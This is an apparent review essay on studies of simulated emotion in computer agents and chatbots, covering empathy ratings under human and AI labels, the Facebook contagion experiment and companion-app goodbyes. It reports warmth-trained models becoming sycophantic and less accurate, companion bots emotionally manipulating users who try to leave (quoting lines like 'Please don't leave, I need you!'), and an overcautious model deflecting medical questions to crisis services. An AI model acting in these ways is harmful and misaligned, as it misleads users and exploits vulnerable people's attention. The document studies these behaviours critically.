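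Even the effect on the bond was modest, with a gap of about a third of a standard deviation on day 27. Bickmore and Picard also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The bond was significantly closer on day 7 by this test, but the difference would have missed the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. The liking and farewell results don't depend on the choice of test.

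They offer several explanations for the lack of effect on exercise. The friendly Laura improved the bond but not agreement about tasks and goals, and all three may be necessary. The study may also have been too small or too short. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the full sample, since they had calculated that they needed 90 people and 89 completed the month. But many participants were already active when they joined, which left less room for improvement.

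The researchers also analysed about 45 of the least active people separately. In the final week, those with either version of Laura, the daily adviser, exceeded 30 minutes of activity on an average of 5.66 days, against 3.36 for those without her. The researchers chose this subgroup after the study had started, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, it supports giving inactive people a daily adviser, but it gives no reason to make the adviser affectionate.

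The paper quotes a participant who didn't know whether Laura cared: "But, it worked for me and I'm happy." She may have been right about herself, but she couldn't know how active she would have been without Laura, and the group without Laura improved too. Among the 41 users who named somebody as the biggest help in getting them to exercise, more chose Laura than chose friends, family or a workout partner. Testimonials like these are easy for a company to collect, but they would have looked much the same whether or not Laura's friendliness made anybody exercise more.

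Three people, all of whom had used the friendly version of Laura, pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. This may have been enthusiasm for a helpful program or an early case of attachment, but the study can't show which. Bickmore and Picard foresaw that marketers could exploit the trust an agent earns over time.

### Creed and Beale's complaint

By the mid-2000s, researchers had built many characters that could smile, frown and express sympathy, but had studied their effects on people much less. Höök (2004) noted in *User-Centred Design and Evaluation of Affective Interfaces* that very few studies had examined the short-term effects on users, and even fewer the long-term ones. Becker and colleagues described the evidence about which emotions an agent should display as "scarce or even inconsistent".

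In *Simulated Emotion in Affective Embodied Agents* (2008), Chris Creed and Russell Beale called research on users' responses to simulated emotion important but often neglected, and reviewed the few studies that had examined those responses. In *Affective interaction* (2009), they wrote that developers often gave agents emotional expressions "without understanding the impact this can have on the user".

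To make scattered results comparable, the 2009 review restated them in terms of the emotional effects they demonstrated, then looked for similarities and inconsistencies between experiments in different domains. It also proposed guidelines for further research. Restating the results is important because a paper might report that "the emotional agent" did better, although its designers had changed the character's face, voice and wording together. Another laboratory could change different features in its own "emotional agent" and get a different result without either laboratory having made a mistake.

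Their complaint was about research prototypes that a few dozen people might use for an hour. The later argument for testing emotional products before release rests on a similar worry, but far more people use those products.

### Seven weeks of advice on fruit and vegetables

Bickmore and Picard's friendly version of Laura differed from the businesslike version in so many ways that nobody could isolate the effect of her sympathy. Creed, Beale and Cowan (2014) focused on emotion in *The Impact of an Embodied Agent's Emotional Expressions Over Multiple Interactions*. They built emotional and unemotional versions of Rachael, an animated health professional who encouraged people to eat more fruit and vegetables, and followed users over 49 days.

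People ate more fruit and vegetables during the programme and lost some of the gain when it ended. The emotional version made no significant difference to how much they ate, even though users said in their comments that they strongly preferred it. Both versions became less appealing over time, which Creed and colleagues describe as a novelty effect.

In two experiments lasting weeks, people preferred the warmer agent but changed their habits no more than people with the cooler one. The emotional Rachael may have been better company, but the evidence doesn't support calling her a better dietary adviser. A designer who had relied on interviews would have concluded that she was the better agent.

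Bickmore and Picard describe a theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, that might explain the gap between liking and behaviour. According to the theory, a likeable and trustworthy source significantly influences decisions of low personal importance, but has little or no influence on decisions that matter a lot to the person. Someone choosing between two brands of cereal might pick the one a pleasant character recommends. But Laura's jokes don't remove the obstacles already familiar to a person who has failed for years to fit exercise around two children and a job.

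Emotional displays changed some behaviour in these experiments. Klein's players spent longer on the game, and twice as many users of the friendly Laura chose the sentimental goodbye. Unlike walking for half an hour, these acts took little effort and happened at the computer. A handful of small studies can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that simulated emotion may more easily affect how long people use a product than whether it improves their lives. A company that tracked only use could wrongly conclude that its product was helping people.

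### Why the results conflicted

The early results were hard to interpret, partly because "emotion" meant something different in each laboratory. Klein's program had no face or voice and expressed sympathy in text. Max had a face but no words, and Laura had gestures and synthesised speech. A failure with any of them might mean that simulated emotion doesn't work, or only that the animation looked odd or the voice sounded flat.

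The character's role mattered too. People may welcome sympathy from an adviser but find it irritating from an opponent, which could explain why empathy increased trust in Brave's experiment but was associated with signs of stress in Becker's. Averaging the two results would produce a small positive or negative effect that didn't reflect what happened in either experiment.

Controls varied in quality. Klein and colleagues compared their supportive program with a version that ignored the delays and a version that only let players vent. The vent version tested whether players just wanted a chance to complain, and complaining alone didn't help. Bickmore and Picard's study included a group with no adviser. Without that group, the general rise in exercise would have appeared to be Laura's effect.

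Small samples would have produced conflicting results even if everyone had used the same character. A common rule of thumb for a two-group experiment is that it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ standard deviations. For a difference of a third of a standard deviation, like the day-27 gap in the bond with Laura, this gives about 144 people per group. With 12 per group, an experiment would detect such a difference only about one time in eight. Most laboratories testing it would find nothing, and the occasional one that got a significant result would probably have overestimated the effect, because only a large gap can reach significance in so small a sample.

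Short sessions also make an agent look better than it is, because they end before the novelty wears off. FitTrack, the exercise system, had varied scripts for each day, yet most of the participants interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point, and a few said that this reduced their motivation to exercise. Current language models repeat themselves much less, so their novelty may wear off more slowly. A four-week trial might end before that happens, which is a reason to run longer studies.

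Höök proposed evaluating emotional interfaces at two levels, checking first whether users understand the emotion on display, then whether the system achieves its purpose and how much the emotion contributes. This helps to diagnose failures. If users had taken Rachael's encouraging smile for a smirk, for example, better animation might have helped, but it would have wasted money if they had read the smile correctly and still eaten the same amount of fruit.

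She was sceptical of formal experiments, however, and preferred open-ended studies of individual users, because averages can hide what is interesting. The FitTrack interviews support her. One user enjoyed the "little conversations" and found Laura very caring, while another liked all the software "except for the animated conversation thing". An average liking score would not show that disagreement. But interviews, like the testimonial from Laura's happy user, leave out what people would have done without the agent.

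### Robots, and the claim that people treat computers socially

Research on emotion in robots grew quickly over the same period but did not become much more uniform. *Survey of Emotions in Human–Robot Interactions* (Stock-Homburg, 2021) reviewed 175 studies from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 71 were about how to generate a robot's emotional expressions, 43 about whether people recognise them and 61 about how people respond. The last question, which Creed and Beale had called neglected, was therefore getting some attention, though still less than how to generate the expressions.

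The recognition studies used different robots, emotions and parts of the body, and Stock-Homburg found little consistency among them. On average, people identified the intended emotion about 58% of the time. They identified happiness most often (66%) and fear least often (44%), and recognised facial expressions no better overall than bodily ones. An experiment on how people respond to a frightened robot may therefore include many participants who don't realise the robot is supposed to be frightened and are responding to something else.

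Many of these experiments also relied on the hypothesis that people respond socially to computers out of habit. Klein and colleagues cited it as a reason to expect that a computer could comfort people by copying what skilled humans do. Their results and Brave's fit the hypothesis, but neither experiment compared the computer with a person saying the same things. Such experiments can show that people respond to a computer's sympathy, but not that they respond as they would to a human's.

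De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch accept that an agent's emotional expressions can affect people's decisions. But they also cite findings from neuroeconomics, which studies the brain during economic choices, that people behave systematically differently with computers than with humans and show different patterns of brain activity. Someone might therefore be polite to a computer that asks for feedback but still treat it differently from a human partner when money is at stake.

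This limits the social-response hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because making a decision about money is a different test from evaluating a lesson. A direct replication would repeat Reeves and Nass's politeness experiment with people who have used computers all their lives. Even if the politeness had disappeared, the result would apply only to plain programs like the one in the original experiment. A chatbot offers many more social cues, so researchers would need to test one separately. They would also need to include a human evaluator to see how polite people are when they know someone's feelings are involved.

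## Single-session experiments: simulated empathy in chatbots

A chatbot and a person can reply through the same text box, so researchers can now compare the two, which the early experiments did not do. They can also tell participants that a person wrote a reply when a model did, or the reverse. This lets them separate the effect of the words from the effect of believing that somebody meant them.

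### Separating the author from the label

In the full version of the design, people write some replies and a language model writes others, and researchers label each reply "human" or "AI" regardless of who wrote it. A woman who has described a bad week at work might get a model's reply with a correct label, the same reply with a false one, or a person's reply with either label. Researchers can isolate the effect of the text on her response by changing the author while keeping the label the same, and the effect of her belief about the author by changing the label while keeping the text the same.

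Participants then usually rate how much empathy the reply's author seems to have. Many researchers divide empathy into three parts: cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, emotional (or affective) empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring enough to want to help.

Researchers usually report the gap between two groups' average ratings in standard deviations, as $d$. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from the higher group gives a higher rating than a random person from the lower group is

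$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of 0.34 gives about 60%, and a $d$ of 0.5 gives about 64%, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the effects below are around this size, so they are real differences between averages that leave plenty of people on the other side.

### Model replies against human ones

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants to rate short texts advising a friend whose relationship might be ending. Participants in earlier research had written some of the texts, and GPT-4 had written the others. Festor and colleagues selected the 50 texts from each source that readers had found most human-sounding, and each new participant rated five of the 100.

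In the first experiment, with 641 people, the model's advice scored higher for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58 on a five-point scale, $d$ = 0.41), cognitive empathy ($d$ = 0.50) and motivational empathy ($d$ = 0.34), with no detectable difference in emotional empathy. The second experiment, with 500 people, showed the same pattern, with larger gaps in quality ($d$ = 0.53) and cognitive empathy ($d$ = 0.68). The paper also gives $d$ = 0.68 for motivational empathy, but its reported averages, 4.28 and 3.93, imply an effect closer to 0.4.

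The human advice here came from strangers writing brief replies for a study. Outperforming them doesn't show that a model would outperform a counsellor or a close friend who knows both partners. The kind of writing may also matter. Festor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers found human-written stories more empathic than a model's, regardless of who they thought had written them.

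Other researchers have measured closeness instead of empathy. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two double-blind trials with 492 students in Germany. Each student spent about 15 minutes trading answers with a stranger, either to small-talk questions or to personal ones, such as one about their most treasured memory. A virtual waiting room and random delays made the exchange feel live, but the researchers had collected every answer in advance. The human answers came from six students, and the rest came from Google's PaLM 2, already an old model when it wrote them in February 2024 as six student characters it had invented.

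When the researchers told students that every partner was human, the students felt closer to the model's characters than to the real people after the personal questions (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale, $d$ about 0.36). After small talk, they felt closer to the real people, though that difference could be due to chance.

Kleinert and colleagues explain the result by self-disclosure. The model's characters used more words about themselves, their emotions and their relationships, and students felt closer to partners who did so. People hold back with strangers because they risk embarrassment or worse, a risk the invented students didn't face. The explanation is plausible, but with only six sets of answers on each side, the model's characters could have differed from the real students in other ways that affected the result. The disclosures were also fictional, since PaLM 2 has no treasured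 memories, so they raise the same false-report problem as "I missed you".

### What the label "AI" changes

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of label experiments, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. In Study 1a, people described a recent emotional experience of their own, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. A model wrote all the replies, but half of the people believed that another participant was writing theirs. Better writing by humans therefore can't explain any advantage for the human label.

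People who believed that a person had replied found the reply more empathic ($d$ = 0.34) and reported a stronger sense of mutual warmth and trust (0.43). Across the nine studies, Rubin and colleagues found that the human label led to more positive and fewer negative emotions, and that the effects held up with different models, reply lengths and delays. The effects came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a "human" reply also rated it lower. This finding is harder to interpret, because the suspicion may have arisen because the reply seemed flat.

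In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025), a student at Stanford, repeated the first study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect among the 272 people analysed was somewhat larger, at 0.47. The average rating was 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label, so people still found the replies very empathic when they thought a machine had written them.

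In the closeness trials, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, and students who saw it wrote answers about 8% shorter. Their closeness still rose by about a point during the conversation. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the data support. Kleinert and colleagues tested whether the model's advantage depended on the label and got a non-significant result ($p$ = 0.155). The label reduced closeness overall, but the trial can't establish that it eliminated the model's advantage.

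Festor and colleagues, by contrast, found that the label had no significant effect in their first experiment. In the second, the human label slightly raised ratings of overall quality and emotional empathy, but had no significant effect on the other two kinds of empathy. The model's advice scored higher for quality under either label. Perhaps the most useful comparison is between correctly labelled advice. In the first experiment, model-written advice labelled AI averaged 3.91 for quality, and human-written advice labelled human averaged 3.64.

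| Experiment | What people judged | Model's text over a person's ($d$) | "Human" label over "AI" label ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | Not compared | 0.34 |
| Zhao | The same | Not compared | 0.47 |
| Kleinert and colleagues, personal questions | Closeness to a partner | About 0.36 (human label only) | About 0.25 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Quality of advice to someone else | 0.41 | Not significant |
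| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | The same | 0.53 | 0.26 |

### Why the label findings differ

The label effects in the table all point the same way, and even in Festor's first experiment the AI label went with slightly lower scores. The results differ mostly in size, most likely because Festor's participants were onlookers. Under the human label, Rubin's participants were told that another participant had just spent a minute thinking about their troubles, while Festor's were told only where some advice to a hypothetical friend had come from. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, a report on Rubin's research, makes a similar point about how people value the time and effort they think somebody has invested.

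This would also explain why Zhao found a clear label effect on emotional and motivational empathy but not on cognitive empathy. Software can detect that someone is sad without caring about her, so learning that software wrote the reply gives her good reason to doubt that anyone cared but little reason to doubt that it understood.

How strongly a study emphasizes the label can also affect its results. In Festor's first experiment, 288 of the 931 people who started couldn't correctly recall their instructions. Festor and colleagues excluded them, but the remaining participants may not have thought much about the label either. In the second experiment, the label appeared on every page with an icon of a person or a robot, and label effects reached significance. Festor and colleagues also measured each kind of empathy with a single question and used a strict threshold for significance ($p$ < 0.01),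 both of which make small effects harder to detect.

They also suggest that people may have got used to AI. Zhao's result from late 2025 counts against this, though it comes from a small sample with a median age of 46. An experiment would distinguish between most of these explanations if it asked the same people to rate replies to their own experiences and to strangers' experiences, under both labels.

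Readers' own interests can also affect how they rate a text. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people rated therapy texts lower once they learned that a machine had written them. The sample was small, and most of the raters were graduate students training to be therapists, who have more reason than most to dislike AI therapy.

People can rate a machine's empathy highly and still prefer to receive empathy from a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants could choose who would respond to them. They chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, according to Michael Inzlicht's *The AI Empathy Paradox*, which calls this a wide margin. About two in five choices, however, went to ChatGPT. Some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait days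 or weeks for a person's reply when they could have had a chatbot's at once. Choosing the human and then preferring the machine's wording isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may want to hear from her brother even if she knows he is bad at condolences.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ratings of empathy don't measure whether a reply is true. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

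The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, so a model that had made 200 mistakes in 1,000 questions would make about 274. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on general knowledge (4.9).

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models will say this doesn't work, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it can help.

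Warm models made more errors than the originals, and the gap widened to 11 points when the user's question included a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is London"). Agreeing with a user's mistake is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user mentioned feeling sad, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. It was 12.1 points when the user expressed both a feeling and a mistaken belief, as someone might by telling a companion app that she has been feeling low and thinks she can stop taking her tablets.

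Some of the publicity made the effect sound larger. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, and in the university's announcement Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". These figures presumably describe the worst combinations of model and question, since the average increase on each of the four tests was below 9 points. The published version is more careful than the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). The preprint said sadness nearly doubled the gap, because it compared 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8. The *Nature* paper uses a baseline of 7.43 and puts the increase at 60%.

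### Is warmth to blame, or the training?

Any further training can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold, blunt style and trained three of the larger models on them. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

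In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) challenged the view that warmth makes models less accurate. Their paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argues that isolating the effect of warmth requires a control model trained on the same data without any change of tone. They trained three small models this way on the same kind of conversations, and this plain training often did as much harm as the warm version. Llama's score on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% either way. A DeepSeek model's score on general knowledge fell from 49% to 35% after plain training, but only to 44% after warm training.

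Both teams could be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations. Llama-8b, the only small model in Ibrahim's experiments, was also the only one whose general knowledge suffered, and it wasn't included in the cold control. Training on old chat logs may harm small models regardless of tone, while in larger models the tone may cause the harm. Testing this would require running the plain control on the larger models.

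The second experiment by Shi and colleagues also gives less reason to think warmth is harmless than their title suggests. They built training data that matched the tests, and training on the warm version did little harm to most scores. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief, warm training lowered honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27% for Llama. Models trained on a version that used warmth only for emotional support, and a firm or professional tone elsewhere, scored higher than the warm-trained models every time. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller drops, of 9 and 13 points, may be partly noise.

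Their results on upset users are mixed. Adding an emotional message to a question made models more honest on the same test, but the untrained Llama's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. So a model that is too cautious, like one that is too agreeable, might give a distressed user a worse answer.

Newer models still have the conflict, though developers can reduce it. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models that were current in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played a user who pushed for a particular answer over five messages. An automated judge scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared and respected their choices. For example, if a man says that his friends humiliated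 him for believing the earth is flat, a good reply would say that it is round and acknowledge that the humiliation must have hurt.

With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations and rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64% to 7% but raised its failures to respond properly to the person from 5.5% to 42%. For Claude Fable 5.1, those failures rose from 2% to 13%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested and made none of them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote those instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests much of the conflict between accuracy and warmth comes from promoting one without measuring the other.

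Conversation length also mattered. Because 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, a test that stopped at one exchange would have missed nearly all of them.

### A good rating is not a benefit

Someone who rates advice about another person's breakup isn't going through that breakup and doesn't benefit if the advice is good. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether their participants needed empathy, and that people in acute need might respond differently. Rubin's participants at least received replies about their own lives and reported how they felt. But everyone in Study 1a got a reply, so the study can't show how much of any relief came from the reply and how much from putting the experience into words.

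Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on an experiment, published in *Science*, about advice on personal conflicts. On average, chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's existing view. People who got advice from a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right, yet they preferred it to a more candid one, even when its advice was bad. A company that chose between the two based on user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one. The earlier finding that empathy training makes models endorse people who are in the wrong suggests that a company might also make a chatbot sycophantic unintentionally, by training it to be empathetic.

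Repetition is also hard to notice in a single session. The title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) refers to a weakness that a rater who sees five replies from different conversations may never notice. Someone who gets the same pattern of sympathy every evening might notice it, as Laura's users did with her scripts. Only trials lasting weeks can show whether it bothers them.

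When a user tells a chatbot about an argument, only the user rates the conversation, so the ratings leave out any effect on the other person. In *Spillover of Empathy*, Che, Fan and Meng (2026) registered a trial to test whether receiving empathy from a chatbot makes people kinder to strangers. They planned for 450 to 600 people to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. One group would discuss a neutral topic, and the other two would discuss a recent personal experience, one with a very empathic chatbot and the other with a less empathic one. Because both of these groups talk about themselves, a difference between them should come from the chatbot's empathy.

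Afterwards, each participant names the longest time, up to 15 minutes, that she would spend helping another participant with a writing task. The computer may then draw a random time. If that time is within her limit, she helps for that long; otherwise, she doesn't help. Naming a lower limit makes her less likely to have to help but can't shorten the task, so she has a reason to answer honestly. The researchers also planned to assess the quality of the help.

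The trial was due to finish in early September 2026, but its registry entry, dated May, contains no results. Sympathy might make people more patient with others, or it might persuade them that they had been right, as happened with users of the sycophantic chatbot. With 150 to 200 people in each group, the trial could easily miss an effect much smaller than 0.3 standard deviations.

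## Controlled experiments on emotional pressure and manipulation

The chatbots in most of those experiments offered comfort or advice. Researchers have also tested emotional pressure, for example whether it can keep people in a conversation they have just tried to end. The experiment that made this kind of research notorious didn't involve a chatbot.

### Facebook's News Feed experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 users. The News Feed, the list of friends' posts that people see when they log in, already showed only a selection. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the experiment changed that selection. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. One group saw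 fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software dropped each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. The posts stayed on friends' own pages, and private messages didn't change. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted emotional words in these users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, and more negative words, by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. Pew Research Center quotes Kramer, who worked at Facebook, describing the result as one fewer emotional word per thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, so guessing from word use which of two people came from which group would be right only about 50.6% of the time.

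People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% less, compared with 0.3% less for people who saw fewer negative posts. A company that wants people to post might care more about this drop than about which words they use.

Kramer and colleagues interpreted the changes as emotional contagion, but they didn't ask users how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem subdued may hold back a cheerful post without being any sadder. Galen Panger, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also points out that hiding positive posts makes the rest of the feed more negative. About 47% of posts were positive and 22% negative, so if no post counted as both, hiding half the positive ones would raise the negative share to about 29%. The extra negative words may therefore be a response to the higher share of negative posts rather than to the missing positive ones. Panger concludes that the experiment doesn't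 settle whether using Facebook harms people's well-being.

### Small averages and large numbers

Kramer and colleagues argued that Facebook's size made their result important. They calculated that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

That is a count of words, though, so we can't use it to work out how many people were worse off. If every user writes one fewer cheerful word per thousand, quite possibly nobody was harmed, however many users there are. The better reason to worry is that a tiny average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If one user in a thousand had a much worse week and the rest noticed nothing, the average would barely change. But 689 people would have had that worse week in Facebook's experiment, and 10,000 in a companion app with ten million users.

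To find those people, researchers would have to look beyond the average and probably recruit users who were already depressed or isolated. These users are also the ones such an experiment is most likely to hurt.

### The dispute over consent

Nobody asked the Facebook users whether they wanted to take part. The paper said they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where the other two researchers had worked, decided the project didn't fall under its programme for protecting research participants, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies the lack of consent beyond the terms of service and the lack of meaningful ethical review by outsiders as the two main objections. EPIC, a privacy group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and Senator Mark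 Warner asked the commission to investigate.

The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, responded within weeks with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that researchers should normally obtain informed consent and let people opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules that require this, but Verma was concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with those principles. The journal did not retract the study, according to *Science journal says Facebook experiment 'a concern'* (2014).

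In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) argues that much of the anger at such experiments comes from a mistake she calls the A/B illusion. People are more suspicious when a company randomly gives users one of two versions than when it gives everybody one untested version. Facebook was already deciding which friends' emotions people saw, and nobody knew how that affected them. Kramer later explained, in a post quoted in Yarkoni's *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, that the company wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. Meyer told Nautilus that nobody had called for a federal investigation over the launch of the platform itself.

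Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn dispute her diagnosis. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people don't dislike a corporate experiment more than they dislike its worst condition. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* adds that people's reactions are highly predictable and that people sometimes don't mind an experiment at all. If this is right, users were angry that Facebook hid their friends' good news, and they would have been just as angry if it had done so to everybody.

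Meyer's argument is strong when a company might reasonably use either version. It is much weaker when one version is a chatbot that begs a lonely person to stay, because a company shouldn't do that to anyone, even in an experiment.

Researchers can avoid manipulating people's emotions by only observing them. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, followed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and compared the emotions in the tweets they saw and wrote, using a statistical baseline instead of changing anyone's feed. But friends may express similar emotions because of a shared experience, such as their team losing, and the baseline removes only some influences of this kind. The outcry over Facebook's experiment may also have made companies more secretive. *Bit by Bit* reports the view that they still run such experiments but no longer discuss them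 in public, though it adds that the dispute may have helped bring about an ethical review process at Facebook.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

A more recent set of studies looks at the moment when users say goodbye to a companion chatbot, which makes their wish to leave unusually clear. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. An app that makes money from advertisements or subscriptions therefore gets a warning just before it loses the user's attention.

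De Freitas and colleagues audited how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 43%, but the counts for the other five apps add up to 374 replies out of 1,000, or 37.4%.

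The manipulative replies were sorted into six tactics. The rarest, at 3%, was to carry on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The table shows the other five, with results from two later experiments.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
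| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. "You're leaving already?" is a normal thing for a friend to say. Three of the apps offer a choice of characters, and on Character.ai users write them, so a companion who grabs the user's arm may be playing a possessive boyfriend that somebody designed. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training or something else. But a companion app can do without such replies, as Flourish does.

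The first experiment tested whether the tactics work. In it, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, then said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Jessie answered with one of the six lines in the table, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a polite, neutral goodbye did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, and the abstract's claim that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from that result. The multiple is large mostly because people who got the neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. The promise added about 80 seconds and three or four messages, partly because people had to reply to find out what the one more thing was.

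Eighty seconds is a short time for one user. But if the effect held outside the laboratory, an app whose users said goodbye a million times a day would gain over 22,000 hours of use a day after those goodbyes.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased Jessie's reply had made them. De Freitas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect went through each feeling. If a line raises curiosity by $a$ points, and each extra point of curiosity goes with $b$ more messages, then curiosity accounts for

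$$a \times b$$

extra messages. By this measure, curiosity helped to explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for extra time, which suggests short, cross replies. Enjoyment explained nothing, so the company couldn't defend the extra use by saying that people were having fun. Guilt didn't explain anything either, although "I exist solely for you" was presumably written to cause it.

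The researchers randomly assigned only the lines, and people rated their feelings after they had finished chatting, so some of the anger could have come from the extra conversation instead of causing it.

The participants' replies are more informative. Two of the researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once after the manipulative line. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, and only 15% were hostile. More than half of those Jessie had told "I need you" were polite, and one participant who faced repeated pleas told Jessie to take care too. This looks a lot like the habitual politeness towards computers that Reeves and Nass found, and here it kept people talking after they had said they wanted to stop.

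A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" line after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. It worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship. The effect of a guilt-based plea might, but 15 minutes with Jessie can't show how someone would respond to the same plea from a companion they had talked to every night for a year.

The last experiment tested how these tactics could hurt the company. Another 1,137 people read a single goodbye on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Restraint and neediness raised those ratings, as the final column of the table shows, and made people more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" line did not detectably worsen any of these measures, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral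 reply.

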